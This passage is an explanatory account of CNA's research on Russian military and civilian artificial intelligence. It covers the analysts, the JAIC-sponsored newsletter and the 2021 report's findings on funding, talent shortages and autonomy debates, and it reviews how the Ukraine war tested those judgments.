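Several of the analysts also hold posts at other institutions. Kofman, Bendett and Edmonds have all been adjunct senior fellows at CNAS, Kofman and Edmonds in its transatlantic security program and Bendett in its technology program. "Adjunct" and "nonresident" usually mean that a person's main job is elsewhere, but these posts can still involve real work for the host. When Kofman joined, for example, CNAS said he would be an important part of its growing research on Russia. Bendett is also a nonresident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and an honorary "Mad Scientist" in a US Army program on future warfare, according to NDIA. Gorenburg is an associate of Harvard's Davis Center and edits the journal *Problems of Post-Communism*. Edmonds has founded a consulting firm, True North Policy.

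Reporters sometimes mention only one of these affiliations. In an article on Russia's military use of AI, Fox News reasonably identified Bendett only as a CNAS fellow, since he was discussing a paper he had written for CNAS. Readers who know him from CNA might mistake the paper's conclusions for those of the CNA program.

Even an article that names CNA may give only its authors' opinions. The August 2026 piece on generals reports the results of a CNA study but includes a note that its views are not necessarily those of CNA, the Navy or the US government. The safest way to tell whose view a claim represents is to trace it to its original source. A claim in a CNA report is a CNA finding, but a remark to a journalist or a post on Gorenburg's personal blog is only the analyst's own view.

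## How Russian AI and autonomy became a research line

Samuel Bendett was writing about Russian military technology well before CNA had a known sponsor for a study of Russian AI. In March 2016 he published an article on the shortage of skilled workers in Russia's defense industry, which CNA's AI report cited five years later. In 2019 he wrote about ground robots and the state's leading role in Russian AI. He also wrote about technology ties between Russia and China that year with Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military technology. Paul Schwartz's chapter on Russian science and technology came out the same year.

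CNA's AI research also drew on a 2019 CNA paper by Richard Connolly, which estimated Russian military spending by what the money buys inside Russia, where labor and materials are cheaper. On that basis, Edmonds and colleagues put the total at $150–180 billion a year, compared with about $60 billion at market exchange rates. They suggested interpreting Russian AI budgets the same way where the work uses local labor and parts. They also report that Russia depends on American, Taiwanese and South Korean chips to run AI, so the adjustment probably matters less for AI than for tanks.

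### The JAIC commission

JAIC commissioned a yearlong project that combined these separate interests and involved nearly the whole team. Eight of the ten people on the program's archived publication list co-wrote the final report, including specialists in the navy, arms control and disinformation.

CNA began with a newsletter, published about every two weeks. Issue 5 of *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020) is dated 1 July 2020, so the first issue probably appeared in early May. The form at the front of the issue lists JAIC as the sponsor but has the same task number as the two European Command reports. That number probably covers work for more than one sponsor.

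For each issue, the analysts searched Russian-language laws, official statements, company announcements, military journals and news. Issue 5 has fourteen short items on government, the military, business and education. Each item ends with its sources and a separate "CNA Commentary", which keeps CNA's analysis distinct from what the Russian sources reported. The issue closes with a longer profile of the Advanced Research Foundation, which is roughly Russia's version of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

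The analysts then used the newsletters to map how ministries, companies, universities and military bodies were connected, and to find subjects that needed more research. CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence helped them judge the technical importance of what they had read. This work led to the May 2021 report, which is more than 220 pages long.

Working this fast made errors more likely. Issue 5 put the 2020 budget of the Digital Economy program, the government's main plan for digital technology, at 498.2 million rubles. The later report gives the whole program an original budget of 1.6 trillion rubles, more than 3,000 times as much. The first figure is probably a mistake, either in the newsletter or in the newspaper it cites.

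### One institute from the newsletter to the report

The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology appears in issue 5 because one of its professors wrote a newspaper article about online teaching. CNA commented that the institute was one of the most significant centers of AI research in Russia. Ten months later, Edmonds and colleagues described it as the focal point of the country's academic work on AI. The government chose it in 2017 to host a national AI center, and in 2019 it had about 250 graduate and 300 undergraduate students in AI.

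The institute was also one of the report's main sources. Its yearly almanac gave the counts of 16,000 active AI researchers and 4,340 journal articles in 2019, and placed Russia between 20th and 30th in the world. A later report from the institute put Russian investment in AI at 350 times less than China's. That figure deserves some caution, because the institute competes for state money and so has a reason to stress underfunding. The world ranking looks more reliable, because a separate index from the consultancy Oxford Insights put Russia 29th of 194 in government readiness for AI.

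Edmonds and colleagues thought that civilian institutions cooperated relatively little with the military, and named Southern Federal University as one of the few exceptions. But in August 2022 the United States sanctioned the Moscow institute for its work on military projects. According to issue 45 of the newsletter, US officials linked it to drones, imaging systems for fighter aircraft and a laboratory supporting military space work. Either the institute's military work had grown quickly or the 2021 study underestimated it.

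### What the 2021 report found

State-owned companies led Russian AI. The most important was Sber, formerly Sberbank, a bank trying to become a technology company. Sber drafted the government's AI roadmap, its national AI strategy and the project to carry out that strategy. In October 2019 Sber estimated that Russia needed 392 billion rubles for AI by 2024. The project the government approved in August 2020 had about 36 billion. That December a deputy prime minister told President Vladimir Putin that the total would be 86.5 billion, including 55 billion from Sber. The bank expected to profit from the results.

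Even these sums may overstate the effort, because the government was slow to spend the money. The Digital Economy program spent 53.6 percent of its budget in 2019, the worst record of any national project, and 20.6 percent in the first nine months of 2020. Private companies also worried that state money would favor large and state-owned firms. The report cites issue 7 of the newsletter on this point and gives survey results showing that 72 percent of large companies used state support, but only 42 percent of small ones did.

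Russia was also short of specialists. A senior official at the digital ministry put the shortage of IT workers at between 500,000 and one million. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, counted 6,000 to 6,500 AI developers in 2019, far fewer than the 16,000 researchers the institute counted. Edmonds and colleagues explain that the two figures measure different groups and that the larger one probably includes people in related fields. About 18,300 students graduated in relevant subjects in 2019, some 2,000 of them from the leading AI universities. Many specialists went abroad, where pay was much better. Russian software developers earned about a quarter as much as American ones.

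The armed forces wanted AI mainly to process information and help commanders decide faster. Russian strategists expected battlefields full of sensors, where the side that made sense of the data first would have the advantage. The military also wanted drones and robots that could do more without an operator. The report also connects AI with nuclear weapons. Russian analysts feared that an American first strike could destroy so many of their missiles that US defenses would stop the rest, so they were interested in technology that might help their nuclear forces survive.

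Russian officials and officers disagreed about how much control to leave to machines. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, the head of a senior military academy, thought greater autonomy was inevitable and Russia should plan for it. Putin said people must ultimately control AI systems, which he called "faithful assistants". Other military writers doubted that AI could replace a commander, because there was too little training data for it to learn creative or risky solutions. Edmonds and colleagues found no attempt to reconcile these views, and could not tell where Russian planners thought human control should end. They attributed the belief that greater autonomy was inevitable partly to Russian views of American and Chinese intentions.

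They judged overall that Russia was unlikely to make breakthroughs in AI but could follow closely behind the leaders and turn their advances into weapons. They compared this with the internet, which Russia did little to invent but learned to use for attacks. A footnote credits the comparison to Gregory Allen, JAIC's chief of strategy and communications, and so discloses that the sponsor's thinking influenced the report. The comparison is open to question because a small group with ordinary computers can do a lot of damage online, while advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power and skilled staff, both of which the report found to be scarce in Russia.

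### Limits and reception

Edmonds and colleagues say that their report is not mainly a technical review, and warn that many people who speak and write about AI in Russia may not understand it. A general's claim that a weapon "uses AI" may therefore be good evidence of what the military wants, but not of what the weapon can do. The military chapter relied more than others on Russian news reports. The chapter on government could draw on official documents, but Edmonds and colleagues expected some ministries to exaggerate their progress to get more money.

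The report reproduces part of an interview with Sergey Levine, a Russian-born AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who said that the best Russian papers in the field appear in English. If he is right, CNA's ability to read Russian gave it little advantage in judging scientific research. That ability helped much more in following laws, budgets and arguments among officers, which are the report's main subjects.

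CNA describes the report as the first major US study of Russia's main initiatives and achievements in AI and autonomy. The report cites two narrower American studies from 2020, one from the Foreign Policy Research Institute on state-owned firms and one from Georgetown University on Russian AI research. CNA's claim is reasonable if it refers to a study of civilian and military AI together.

Hildebrandt (2021), a researcher at the University of Bonn, reviewed the study in the German journal *SIRIUS*. He called it comprehensive and noted that it relied almost entirely on open Russian sources. He added that Russia's leaders rarely reveal the current state of their military AI, so the weapons the study describes are largely earlier generations. The review mostly summarizes the study and does not test its findings against other evidence. It goes further than the study in one place, on automated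 warfare. Hildebrandt describes networked systems meant to replace people almost completely at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, while Edmonds and colleagues describe Russian speculation about full replacement mainly at the lower levels.

The Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate school in California, also shared the work. Its short notice *AI and Autonomy in Russia* reproduces part of the executive summary. Mortimore (2021), in *AI and Autonomy in Russia Update*, summarized a later newsletter for the school's blog a week after the newsletter came out. These notices brought the research to military readers, but they don't show that it influenced any decision.

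### The newsletter after the commission

The newsletter continued after the report, probably following a break. Issue 20 of CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2021) is dated 16 February 2021, and issue 23 came out on 8 October under a new title, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021). Only two issues appeared in the nearly eight months between them. The newsletter then returned to its old pace, with another 22 issues in the next eleven months.

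The latest known issue is number 45, of 7 September 2022. It is unclear who was paying for the newsletter by then. Issue 23 cites the Navy's 2016 general contract and issue 45 cites its successor, but neither names the office that requested the work. JAIC may have continued to pay, or another office may have taken over.

The autumn 2021 issue describes a field still expanding. The Russian government was offering businesses more than 5 billion rubles in AI subsidies by 2024, and 36 universities and scientific organizations had competed for six research grants. The army had started a five-year course for officers who would command drone units. The analysts used budgets to judge how serious a plan was. When the space agency announced a study of robot guards for its sites, they noted that the study would cost only about $7,500 and concluded that nobody was building the robots yet.

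### What the war changed

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let the analysts compare Russian plans with Russian practice. It also changed their sources, and by July Telegram channels had become a main source of current information on the war, according to issue 42. One of the writers CNA followed there, the military editor Viktor Murakhovsky, wanted each tank to have small expendable drones that could look over hills and around corners. A few weeks after his post, volunteers tested a commercial drone from a tank.

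Wartime sources varied in quality even within one issue. Issue 45 repeats a report by the Russian state news agency TASS that Russian forces had killed 37 Ukrainian drone operators in two days, without questioning the number. The same issue describes a training event for drone pilots. The event's pro-Russian organizers admitted that their side was acutely short of operators because Ukraine was finding and targeting them. The admission is more credible than the casualty claim because the organizers had little reason to invent a weakness, though they may have stressed it to attract volunteers.

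CNA's *A Year's Reflection*, a short paper published in September 2022 by analysts who had worked on the 2021 report, compared that report's judgments with events. They found that Russia had used reconnaissance drones with some effect to direct artillery and missiles, but had lost many of them. It lacked long-range combat drones and might be turning to Iran to supply them. It had used mine-clearing robots only sporadically, and armed ground robots and uncrewed vessels were absent. Cheap Chinese quadcopters, many of them supplied by volunteers, had become important to both armies.

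The analysts had not identified any use of AI by Russian forces in Ukraine during the first seven months of the war, despite years of Russian statements about AI in military decision-making. They were careful about what this meant. Software that sorts targets, unlike a drone, usually can't be seen in a photograph.

Russia's Advanced Research Foundation developed the Marker ground robot to test military AI, and CNA profiled it in July 2020. Two years later, the Russian National Guard was still setting requirements for a production version that would patrol important sites and intercept drones. This fits a judgment in the 2021 report that Russia is good at building prototypes but poor at producing them in quantity.

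The war changed CNA's assessment of international cooperation more than any other part of its analysis. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues had expected Russia's growing ties with technologically advanced countries to bring some benefit. By September 2022 CNA judged that Russia had lost most of its partnerships. American, European and South Korean sanctions had made cooperation on AI largely impossible, and the Chinese company Huawei had partly withdrawn for fear of being sanctioned itself.

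The break was incomplete, however, as Samsung's courses at Russian universities survived the first months of sanctions. According to the 2021 report, Samsung taught AI and other computing courses to more than 1,000 students a year at 34 Russian universities. About 500 students from 26 universities graduated from the program in the academic year that ended in summer 2022, according to issue 45, though the two student figures may not measure the same thing.

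Other judgments from 2021 held, and the problems behind them got worse. More specialists left the country, and officials considered bringing back a Soviet rule that made state-funded graduates work for three years where they were needed. Private companies were likely to depend even more on the state and large corporations. The analysts still saw little chance of Russia matching the United States or China in the medium term, and now called the outlook "bleak". They presented the paper as their reflections and cited few sources, so readers cannot check most of its claims directly.

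Russian work on AI continued in 2022. The defense ministry announced plans for an AI department in April 2021 and formally created it in August 2022. That summer, the technology company Yandex released a language model for anyone to use, with 100 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Yandex had probably done most of the work before sanctions took full effect, so the release is little evidence of what Russian companies could do afterwards.

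CNA's later wartime studies extended the subject to strategic stability, future warfare and the Russian cyber industry. By 2025 its public work on the topic, such as the April podcast with Bendett, focused more on drones than on AI in general. CNA's web page on its Russian AI research still lists Edmonds, Bendett and Anya Fink as contacts, although Fink has left.
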